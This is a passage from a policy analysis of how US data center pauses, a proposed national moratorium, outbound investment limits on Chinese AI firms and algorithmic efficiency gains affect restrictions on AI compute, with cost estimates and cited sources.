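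Other counts are much lower. Reporters at the Texas Tribune could identify 248 planned data centers in the state, though hundreds more are at earlier stages, according to KETR's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). The United States planned to add 12 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026, and companies delayed or canceled half of that, according to Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*. The data center requests in the Texas queue total about 36 times the 12 gigawatts planned nationally.

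A company that wants one site can apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. Other applicants have no tenant yet and hope to find one once they have a connection. Utilities have also warned that technology companies could reserve far more power than they will use, according to *U.S. AI boom is completely upending the electricity market* in Tom's Hardware. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that Texas regulators could not easily sort the real projects from the rest because only 28 of the 377 companies they surveyed about power and water use had answered.

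Duplicate applications make leakage hard to measure because they can cause it to be understated or overstated. Suppose a company has applied for the same project in New York, Ohio and Texas. If New York refuses and the company builds in Ohio, the project has moved, but Ohio records no new application. If the company had always preferred Ohio, its withdrawal from New York looks like a result of the ban even though it would have withdrawn anyway. A better count would follow individual companies and compare the capacity they put into operation. Records of that capacity will begin to accumulate around 2028 for the 2026 pauses.

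### Building in another state or country

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that US utilities take more than 55 months to process connection requests of 200 MW or more. If a state pauses construction for a year, a company that already has a place in another state's queue can therefore move fairly quickly, but one without a place may do better to wait for the pause to end.

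A site in another state should cost about as much as the one it replaces, so the cost premium for moving is probably close to 1, apart from what the company has already spent on the abandoned site. Data center companies charge around $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment for the building, and they can use the same chips anywhere in the country. Taxes could even make moving cheaper. New York's governor wants to repeal the sales tax exemption for large data centers, while Texas gives them more than $1 billion in tax breaks a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

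The rest of the country could easily absorb the projects New York refuses, since the Genesee County project is about 4% of the capacity that companies planned to add nationally in 2026. But companies have fewer and fewer places to go, and one refused in one county could soon face a similar vote in another. At least 100 local governments had adopted pauses by July, according to Brookings, and by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Oregon's governor asked the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits.

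Developers can add much less capacity abroad for now. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That averages 0.46 gigawatts a year, while the United States was still on course to add about 6 gigawatts in 2026 after delays and cancellations. Gulf governments could speed up construction if American companies had nowhere else to go, but they would need the same scarce transformers and turbines as everyone else. Allianz reports waits of several years for important grid equipment.

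### Generating power on site

A company that cannot get a grid connection can install its own generators, usually gas turbines. The Texas pause exempts data centers that do this. Meta and xAI had already powered the first stages of large sites with hundreds of megawatts from their own generators. xAI's Colossus in Memphis, a 350-megawatt site when Epoch AI described it, later switched to grid electricity outside peak hours and kept its generators for peak hours.

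Epoch AI regards off-grid power as a stopgap. It knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation, which would require major new infrastructure such as a gas pipeline. That limit may have risen since, because the power capacity of the largest single site doubles about every ten months. The limit also applies per site, and a company can have several.

Whether developers can avoid a restriction by generating their own power depends on what the government has restricted. New York stopped issuing environmental permits, so a company there gains nothing by leaving the grid and would probably need further permits for the turbines. In Texas the restriction is on the grid connection, so a developer that builds its own gas plant avoids it completely. The pause there may therefore push larger developers toward a dirtier source of power without reducing their compute.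 No published count shows how many have switched.

Generators also create opposition. In Memphis, residents who already had high cancer risks feared that xAI's turbines would make the air worse. A community group set up its own pollution monitoring, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued the company. In November 2026 the city chose a short pause on data centers over a one-year moratorium, according to BD+C's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026). xAI got computing capacity sooner by generating its own power, but building in Memphis became harder for later companies.

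### What electricity adds to the cost of compute

On-site power often costs more than grid power. How much this matters depends on electricity's share of the cost of compute, which we can estimate from Epoch AI's figures for a 10-gigawatt cluster. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the Nvidia racks about $150 billion. Assuming the racks last four years and the buildings fifteen, that is $37.5 billion a year for the racks and $6 billion for the buildings, or $43.5 billion in total. At full power all year, the cluster would use 87.6 million megawatt-hours.

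| Electricity price per MWh | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Electricity's share | Cost premium over $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $4.4 billion | $47.9 billion | 9% | 1.00 |
| $100 | $8.8 billion | $52.3 billion | 17% | 1.09 |
| $200 | $17.5 billion | $61.0 billion | 29% | 1.27 |

Doubling the electricity price from $50 to $100 makes compute 9% more expensive, and quadrupling it adds 27%. Electricity's share of the cost here is higher than the 2–6% that Cottier and colleagues found for four older models, mainly because their total included research staff. The share would also be smaller if the calculation included interest and network costs and accounted for clusters not always running at full power.

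A year's delay adds about as much cost as the highest price in the table. If the racks stand unused for the first of their four years because the site has no power, the developer has to recover $150 billion over three years instead of four, which raises the yearly cost of the racks from $37.5 billion to $50 billion. With electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, the total yearly cost becomes $60.4 billion, a premium of 1.26. To avoid this delay, a developer should be willing to pay almost $200 per megawatt-hour for power that is available immediately.

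A developer that has not yet bought its chips avoids this loss and can buy better ones later, but it falls behind. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a developer that started level with the leader and could not expand for a year would end the year with about 30% of the leader's capacity.

New York and Texas both want data centers to pay more of the grid's costs. That may protect households from higher bills, but on these figures it would do little to slow training. Refusing to connect a data center slows training much more, at least until the developer finds another source of power.

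### One training run over several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can divide a training run among several. Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model among nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested the method with a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart.

Epoch AI worked out how to do this for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the size of the run in the section on weaker chips. The 10-gigawatt cluster would consist of 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber would connect them. Every site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch of training data. After each batch, the sites would exchange and combine their calculated adjustments, then update all the copies.

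The cluster has to make this exchange about 1.8 million times, so to finish in 100 days it can spend about 4.8 seconds on each batch. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, so at 16 bits each, one set of adjustments is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). Links of 6 petabits per second would transfer this in 0.19 seconds, and the signal would take another 0.024 seconds to travel through the fiber. Each exchange would therefore take about 0.22 seconds, which would lengthen the run by less than 5% even if the chips did nothing during the exchange.

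A link of that size would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would be cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the cost of the buildings, and about 0.2% once the racks are included. Allowing for the longer run, the cost premium is at most about 1.05.

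This is an engineering estimate, and nobody has built such a network for training. More links mean more failures, and the developer would need permits for each site and for fiber across several states. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get them, since a future training method might need more communication than long-distance links can provide. The response time is therefore uncertain, and the 5% figure is best read as the cost once the network is working.

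Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if the centers cut their consumption for 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. Much of that power is available only in amounts of a few hundred megawatts per location, which favors developers that can train models across several sites.

Multi-site training also makes size limits easier to comply with. The smaller run from the section on weaker chips, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, would need about 126 MW on Nvidia chips, including cooling. Three sites of 42 MW would each be below New York's threshold. Connecting them with 300 kilometers of new fiber would cost about $18 million at Epoch AI's prices, compared with $2.4 billion for the racks. New York's legislature has passed a bill with a 20 MW threshold, which would require seven sites for the same run. The developer would still need local approval for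 each site, which may be a greater obstacle than the fiber.

### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The Senate bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 MW with very dense racks or liquid cooling, whatever they are used for. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reports that most members of both parties reject the idea, so the bill is mainly useful as a test case for how a broader rule would work.

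The bill would block most of the workarounds available under the state pauses. Companies could not avoid it by moving to another state or generating their own power. Splitting a run across small sites would not help either, because the first part of the definition has no minimum size. The bill would also stop projects already under construction, whereas Singapore let such projects continue.

Purser argues that companies would build in other countries instead, and an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) names the Nordic countries and India as likely destinations. Purser points out that data centers kept spreading across Southeast Asia during Singapore's pause. But Singapore is a small country next to a neighbor with plenty of land and power, and it turned away perhaps 150 to 300 MW a year, while the United States would turn away thousands.

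As a rough calculation, suppose the moratorium stops the 6 gigawatts a year that the United States would otherwise add. The Gulf's projected growth is 0.46 gigawatts a year and Johor's recent growth is about 0.5, most of it not yet built, for a total of roughly 1 gigawatt a year. If the moratorium doubled construction in both places, the extra capacity would offset about 16% of the American loss. If it tripled construction, this leakage rate would be 32%. The Nordic countries, India and others would add to this, so the true figure could be considerably higher. It would probably still be well below the rate for a single state, because a New York project can move to almost any state with spare power.

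Leakage would also take time. A moratorium would stop American construction at once, but a foreign site planned from that day would take up to two years to build, and longer without a grid connection. Early leakage would come mostly from foreign projects already under way, whose owners could switch to American tenants. A five-year moratorium would give other countries time to build much more, as Johor did.

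The bill's sponsors expected this problem and included a ban on exporting chips, servers or networking equipment to AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), the ban would stop a global race to build dangerous AI. If the ban worked, the Gulf and Malaysia could still construct data centers but would have few modern chips to put in them, and leakage would be much lower than calculated above.

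To count as comparable, however, a country would need laws on the release of AI products, job losses, utility bills, local consent and union labor, and probably no country has all of them. Purser objects that the United States would be using its influence over the chip supply for domestic priorities that have little to do with AI safety. The ban would also leave Nvidia with almost no lawful customers for new AI chips, since American companies could not upgrade their data centers and most foreign companies could not buy the chips. Other governments and chip companies would press hard for exemptions, and each exemption would create a new destination for the displaced projects.

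Opponents in Congress worry most about China. Senator John Fetterman endorsed the view that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag." This is a serious concern about who leads in AI, but only a small part of it is about leakage. China would keep building data centers regardless of an American moratorium, and shortages of processor dies and memory limit how much faster it could build them. One Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI studied in November 2026, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A moratorium would let China catch up even with no leakage, because American capacity would stop growing while Chinese capacity kept growing.

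## Investment records where capital is restricted

No government appears to cap what a developer may spend on training a model, but governments do restrict who may invest in AI companies, so the evidence on capital comes from those restrictions. The main case is the American limit on investment in Chinese AI, in force since January 2025. Most American investors had already pulled back from China by then, and within seven months state investors from five Chinese cities had put money into one developer, Zhipu.

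### The American rule and its exceptions

In August 2023, President Biden ordered limits on US investment in China, and the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) turned the order into a rule. The rule bans some deals and requires investors to report others, and both requirements apply to chips and quantum technology as well as AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), both also cover joint ventures, new facilities in China, some loans and some stakes in foreign funds. The Treasury does not review deals one by one, so investors must determine whether the rule bans a deal or only requires a report.

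The rule has large exceptions, since Americans may still buy publicly traded shares and may put up to $2 million into a fund that invests in Chinese AI. The Treasury was targeting investment likely to bring "both capital and intangible benefits," such as advice and business contacts, and people who buy listed shares bring money but hardly any advice. Because the rule leaves a good deal of American capital unrestricted, it is a weak test of what would happen if a government tried to limit a developer's money itself.

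Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025, for seven years. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed a much stricter version, which would ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system. Investors would lose the option of simply reporting such deals (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). The law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027 (Rhodium Group, *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*).

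The existing outbound investment rule sorts AI investments partly by how much compute the company uses for training. The Treasury now wants to drop that test because developers also improve their models with synthetic data and new methods applied after the main training run, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*. In effect, the Treasury concluded that developers can substitute these inputs for compute well enough to make a compute threshold unreliable.

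The enforcement record is short. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months across all three technologies. The Treasury announced its first penalty on October 7, 2026. Amidi, an American company, had to pay $200,000 because a Chinese fund it controlled had put about $90,000 into a Shanghai robotics start-up without reporting it. Notifications cover only the deals that investors may still make, so there is no record of the deals that the rule prevented.

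### The fall in foreign investment before 2025

Foreign investors began leaving China years before the rule. The table uses Rhodium Group data from The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money*, figures from the data company Preqin, S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024), and estimates by the data company Dealroom, as reported by China Innovation Watch. All four cover start-ups in general.

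| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US venture capital invested in China | $14.4 billion (2018) | $1.3 billion (2022) |
| Foreign venture funding in Greater China | $67 billion (2021) | $19 billion (2023) |
| Total value of rounds with US venture investors | $8.26 billion (2022) | $3.93 billion (2023) |
| US share of Chinese start-up funding | over 20% (2017–2018) | under 2% (early 2025) |

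The first row shows a 91% fall before Biden signed the order. The first and third rows give different sums for 2022, probably because one counts only the American money and the other counts all the money in every round in which an American took part.

Some of the early decline was still an effect of the rule, because investors saw it coming. InvestmentNews' *US venture capitalists gain greater access to China* reports that political tension and the prospect of legislation had led many firms to pull back long before August 2023. Osawa, in *U.S. Investors Are Bailing Out of China Funds*, describes American institutions suddenly ending their support for Chinese funds around the time the venture firm Sequoia split off its China business that June. Measuring the response time from January 2025 would leave out these earlier withdrawals.

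Chinese investors were also withdrawing, and no American rule applied to them. Chinese start-ups had raised $26 billion in 2024 by September, more than 82% below the 2021 peak, according to Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024). Foreigners had supplied only 19% of that, so their departure can't explain most of the collapse. Neither can an American rule that took effect four months later.

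Investment in AI held up better. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a report from the data company PitchBook, shows the annual total falling from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023, then recovering to $11 billion in 2024. In 2025, the rule's first year, it was $10.5 billion. That 5% drop is well within normal variation, and the number of deals rose. However, the category is broad and includes an electric car maker and a company that sells augmented-reality glasses.

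How much American investment the rule itself kept out depends on the baseline. If Americans would have supplied 2% of the 2025 total without the rule, it kept out about $200 million. If their share would have returned to 20%, it kept out about $2.1 billion. The low figure fits the trend better, but the Chinese government told several AI companies in 2026 to turn American investors away, which suggests that some still wanted to invest.

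Even the historical share of foreign investment is uncertain. RANE's *Biden's Ban on AI, Quantum and Chip Investments Opens a New Theater* (2023) reports a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that American investors took part in 37% of Chinese AI funding by value between 2015 and 2021. Tng and George put deals with investors from any foreign country at 9–10% of the total at their peak. Counting the full value of every round that included an American investor would inflate the first figure, but that alone may not explain a fourfold difference.

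### Studies of who replaces lost investors

The most relevant study, *Coming to the Rescue*, examines how Chinese venture funds reacted to an earlier shock, the tariffs of the US–China trade war. It uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in outcomes for a group exposed to the shock with the change for a less exposed group over the same period. According to slides by Gong, government funds kept investing more steadily than independent funds and partly replaced them in financing start-ups, especially the more innovative start-ups. Independent funds hold back when it looks difficult to sell their shares at a profit within a few years, as they need to do, while government funds worried less about this.

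Unlike tariffs, which hurt a start-up's business, the 2025 rule only removes some of its potential investors. The same mechanism should still apply, because a state fund willing to wait for returns can replace private investors regardless of why they left.

By contrast, *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* by Paine, Townsend and Xu reviews the effects of American limits on foreign investors and finds that they also harm domestic venture firms and start-ups. Investors often share deals and rely on each other's networks, so losing one can make the others less willing to invest. In the theory section's terms, foreign and domestic private capital look like complements in the United States. This is compatible with the finding on China if private investors withdraw together and only the state replaces their capital. A country without large state funds would then find lost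 capital harder to replace than China did.

### Where Chinese developers found money

Zhipu's record is the most detailed. In December 2024, just before the rule took effect, the company raised 3 billion yuan from investors including the Chinese venture firm Legend Capital. It raised another 3 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2025, all from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Beijing and Shanghai, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) dates the first of the 2025 rounds to March, two months after the rule took effect.

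Two months is a short time to arrange an investment, and investors had known about the order since 2023. Local governments also had their own reasons to back a national AI champion. Tng and George count more than 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, up from fewer than ten per year before 2018, so the state's role had been growing for years.

The table lists large funding rounds by Chinese model developers. The share sold is the amount raised divided by the company's valuation after the round. Most of the figures come from Tng and George.

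| Developer | Date | Raised | Company value | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | March 2024 | $654 million | $2.55 billion | 26% |
| Baichuan | July 2024 | $689 million | $2.75 billion | 25% |
| Zhipu | December 2024 | about $420 million | $2.8 billion | 15% |
| Zhipu (state investors) | January–July 2025 | $419 million | $5.6 billion | at least 7% |
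| DeepSeek | August 2025 | $700 million | not reported | unknown |
| StepFun | January 2026 | $567 million | not reported | unknown |
| Zhipu (Hong Kong listing) | January 2026 | $552 million | $6.7 billion | 8% |
| Moonshot | January 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion | 7% |

The four fundraisings of 2024 total about $2.8 billion, and those from January 2025 to January 2026 total $2.9 billion, excluding MiniMax's Hong Kong listing. The rule had no visible effect on these totals.

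Gulf investors played a small, early role in the Chinese investment record. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, is among Zhipu's earlier investors and did not replace American investors whom the rule had driven out.

China's large technology companies matter more than its AI venture market. Alibaba and Tencent both own stakes in Zhipu and develop models themselves. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan (roughly $18 billion) in the year to March 2026, largely in cloud computing and data centers, and that Tencent invested 53 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026. Alibaba alone spent more than the Chinese AI venture market did in 2025. The American investment rule barely affects either company, because both can spend their own profits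 and Americans may buy their listed shares.

### Hong Kong and the exception for listed shares

Zhipu became the first large-language-model developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a listing, took about 70% of the offering, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that they included Beijing state capital. Taikang Life Insurance and two other Chinese financial companies took nearly 70% of the shares set aside for these investors, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

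Hong Kong investors applied for more than 1,159 times the Zhipu shares offered to them, and international investors applied for about 15 times theirs. MiniMax's offering, which closed the same week, drew applications for 1,209 times the available shares (China Daily, 2026). These multiples overstate demand because applicants in a popular listing often ask for far more shares than they expect to get. Even so, Zhipu could probably have sold more shares at its offer price.

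Some of the buyers may have been American. On December 23, 2025, about two weeks before the listing, the Treasury confirmed that Americans may agree to buy shares ahead of a public offering, provided the shares are trading when the buyers receive them. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026), reads this as allowing Americans to be cornerstone investors. A Chinese developer can thus regain access to American money by going public. The proposed rule would keep the exception for listed shares while banning nearly every private stake.

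Zhipu began preparing to list in Shanghai in April 2025 but got no response from the securities regulator and switched to Hong Kong by mid-December, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). It listed nine months after it began preparing and a year after the American rule took effect, and state funds provided capital in the meantime.

### Chinese limits on American money

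China now also restricts the same investments. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had told Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American money unless the government approved it, and had told ByteDance not to let Americans buy existing shares without clearance (The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*). The companies did not comment. In data from after April 2026, the effects of the American rule will be hard to separate from those of the Chinese restrictions.

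Manus, a start-up with Chinese origins, took money from the American venture firm Benchmark, then tried to escape the restrictions by changing its legal home to Singapore. Rhodium Group writes that this made it hard for the Treasury to justify reviewing Benchmark's investment. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) reports that Meta later agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion and that China blocked the purchase. New Chinese rules, effective June 1, 2026, allow security reviews when capital, technology or staff move abroad. The Treasury's proposal would count a company as Chinese if its main business activities are in China, wherever it is registered. A developer that leaves China to reach foreign capital now has to satisfy both the Chinese and American governments.

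### What replacement capital costs

Chinese developers have given up less of their companies for each dollar raised, which is the opposite of what should happen when capital becomes scarcer. Moonshot sold 40% of itself for $1 billion in 2024 and 7% for $700 million in 2026, so the price of each percentage point rose from $25 million to $100 million. Zhipu's value doubled between December 2024 and July 2025, while it was selling shares only to the state.

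This doesn't show that the premium was zero. AI companies gained value everywhere during those years, and Chinese ones might have gained more with American bidders in the market. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow who testified to a House committee, contrasts the position of Chinese start-ups with the "trillion-dollar valuations" of their American rivals. That gap has many causes besides the investment rule, including the shortage of chips.

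Even a large rise in the cost of capital adds only moderately to the cost of compute. Suppose a developer buys $100 of chips that last four years and must earn its investors 15% a year. It needs $35 a year to repay them. If scarce capital pushes the required return to 25%, it needs $42 a year, or 1.2 times as much. Both rates are invented, but a rise of ten percentage points would be severe, and the increase is still smaller than the premium on smuggled chips, for which buyers have paid 1.3 to 2 times the usual price.

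American venture investors bring contacts, recruits and experience with fast-growing companies as well as money. The Treasury most wanted to block this help, but the premium doesn't account for it. A municipal fund from Zhuhai may offer less of it, but may be able to provide land or official support that an American firm could not. The investment records don't include a value for either kind of help.

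### How much capital the routes can supply

There are good reasons to think capital is the easiest input to replace. Chips differ by maker, model and performance, but money from Hangzhou can cover the same expenses as money from California. Zhipu found new investors within months, at a higher valuation. The Congressional Research Service records a related complaint from American business groups that foreign firms could fill any gap Americans leave in China.

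The Treasury's plan to persuade allies to adopt similar limits would have little effect. The 2025 law directs the government to seek such cooperation, and Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners. But most of the replacement money was Chinese, and Tng and George find that deals with foreign investors have since fallen to 3.7% of total deal value. Even if every ally took part, there would be little foreign investment left to cut.

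The sums in the Chinese record are small. The largest fundraising round in the table is $1 billion. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or $1 billion about every 14 hours. Many investors can contribute to a $500 million round, but very few can put tens of billions into one company.

The largest Chinese sources of capital also fall far short of American spending. Alibaba's plan of $53 billion over three years averages about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. BOFIT cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers in 2025 as Chinese companies did. China's new state venture fund totals $138 billion, about a fifth of one year's spending by the four American companies, and robotics is one of its main targets.

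Low investment in Chinese developers may reflect limited access to chips rather than a shortage of capital. An investor has little reason to give a developer $20 billion if it can't buy $20 billion worth of chips. Chan testified that both the chip controls and limited capital caused the shortage of compute at Chinese developers, but the investment totals don't show how much each contributed. The demand for Zhipu's shares suggests that money was not the tighter limit for a company of its size.

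American developers have drawn on the few investors with larger sums. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all taken money from sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, and from companies that sell them chips or cloud computing. No law had cut them off from other investors, so their fundraising is evidence of how much capital exists but provides little evidence about evasion. Some developers can also be selective about their investors. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026) reports that several American AI companies, including SpaceX, kept Chinese investors out of their stock market listings.

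Suppliers could make a limit on capital especially hard to enforce. A cloud company can let a developer use its chips now and pay later, or accept shares as payment, so the developer gets compute without raising cash from investors. A rule that covered only share purchases would miss deferred payment. However, the supplier still has to pay for the hardware and takes a risk that grows with the developer's bill, so this route also depends on a few very rich companies.

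### Renting and the need for capital

Renting chips lowers the amount a developer has to raise. Zhipu spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, including 1.15 billion on computing services. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the section on weaker chips would need 58,000 B200s for 100 days, or about 139 million chip-hours. At the hourly prices that Tencent's Japanese contract implies for terms of three to five years, the run would cost $255 million to $423 million. Zhipu's Hong Kong listing raised enough to pay for that, but only about a quarter of the $2.2 billion or so needed to buy the chips.

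A research program uses more computing than its final training run. If the final run made up 12% of all research computing, as Epoch AI estimates for MiniMax, the full program would cost $2.1 billion to $3.5 billion even with rented chips. None of the start-ups in the table has raised that much in a single round, so the most they can spend is already less than a frontier program costs.

The remote access rule of November 2026 makes capital more important. A start-up that loses its rented chips abroad and cannot rent others has to buy hardware, and the 185,000 Huawei 910C boards for the same run would cost about $3 billion. Alibaba could pay that from two months of its current investment budget. Zhipu would have to raise more than five times what its listing brought in. A limit on investors that seemed harmless while start-ups could rent chips may therefore start to restrict them once another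 rule prevents renting, and it would affect them long before it affected the large technology companies.

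## Measured gains from better algorithms and from copying other models

The American chip rules, the pauses on data centers and the limits on investment all leave know-how unrestricted. Developers can find better training methods themselves or read about them in other people's papers. They can also copy some of a finished model's abilities by training on its answers.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

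Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance in successive years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the usual historical reference, found that this compute halved about every eight months, close to a threefold improvement per year. Its data end in 2023 and mainly cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold improvement per year.

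If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute reaches the rival's current level in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3 = 2.1). This assumes that the developer learns of every improvement and that its compute stays the same. If its compute also grew fivefold a year, as the compute of the largest training runs has, it would reach that level in ten months, though the rival would have advanced further by then.

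Long records are hard to find because models soon answer nearly every question on a test correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests into one scale. Each model gets a capability number and each test a difficulty, and a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty matches its capability. They then assume that

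capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

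The estimate of 6 has a range of 1 (no progress) to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 family implies 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 family implies 20 times. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

A restricted developer mostly needs to repeat what others have already done, which may be easier than advancing the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organization MIRI, estimates how fast the compute needed to match an earlier result falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any model before them. The median estimate is a 16-fold fall per year, and a mean that weights the scores by the author's judgment is about 60-fold.

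Estimates for single scores range from 2 times a year to 30,000 times a year, and the highest is based on six models released within seven months. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* that developers increasingly tune models to the tests and that newer models shift compute from training to use. But he agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up, and he predicted a 13-fold fall for one score over the year to September 2026.

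Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and settles on an estimate of about 10 times a year. It also describes a serious objection by the economist Parker Whitfill to the 2024 estimate, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, growth might be up to nine times slower.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Range | Delay with a tenth of the compute |
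|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 2–6× | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | not given | 10 months |
| MIRI, author's overall view | 20× | 2–200× | 9 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | not given | 7 months |

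The last column also shows when a regulator would have to cut a legal limit on training compute to a tenth of its original level, which is after about two years at the slowest of these rates and seven months at the fastest. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this problem.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

All these rates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most innovations each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all the innovations together reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

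Two other changes mattered far more, and their value grew with the size of the training run. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a low level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the two changes together account for a factor of about 1,300, while everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted accounts for a factor of only 2.6.

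If this is right, a developer whose compute is frozen by a rule would gain much less each year than historical rates suggest. Epoch AI derives an annual gain of 2.23 times from these results, which would put a developer with a tenth of the compute almost three years behind. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the extrapolation goes to 10²³. The experiments also leave out better data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the measured progress. Capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than methods that need scale do.

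Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, while the compute behind the best model grew almost 5,000-fold. Know-how mattered much more for weaker models, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15%, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold.

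Ho and colleagues give know-how a larger role. They estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods and data would still add about 0.3 points a year on their scale (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with the 0.55 points a year that the frontier actually gained. On their central estimate, know-how alone could sustain about half the recent pace. The disagreement may be partly due to dates, because their data run to GPT-5 and so include more of the models that reason at length before answering, which were a large advance in method.

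### Whether chip controls made Chinese developers more efficient

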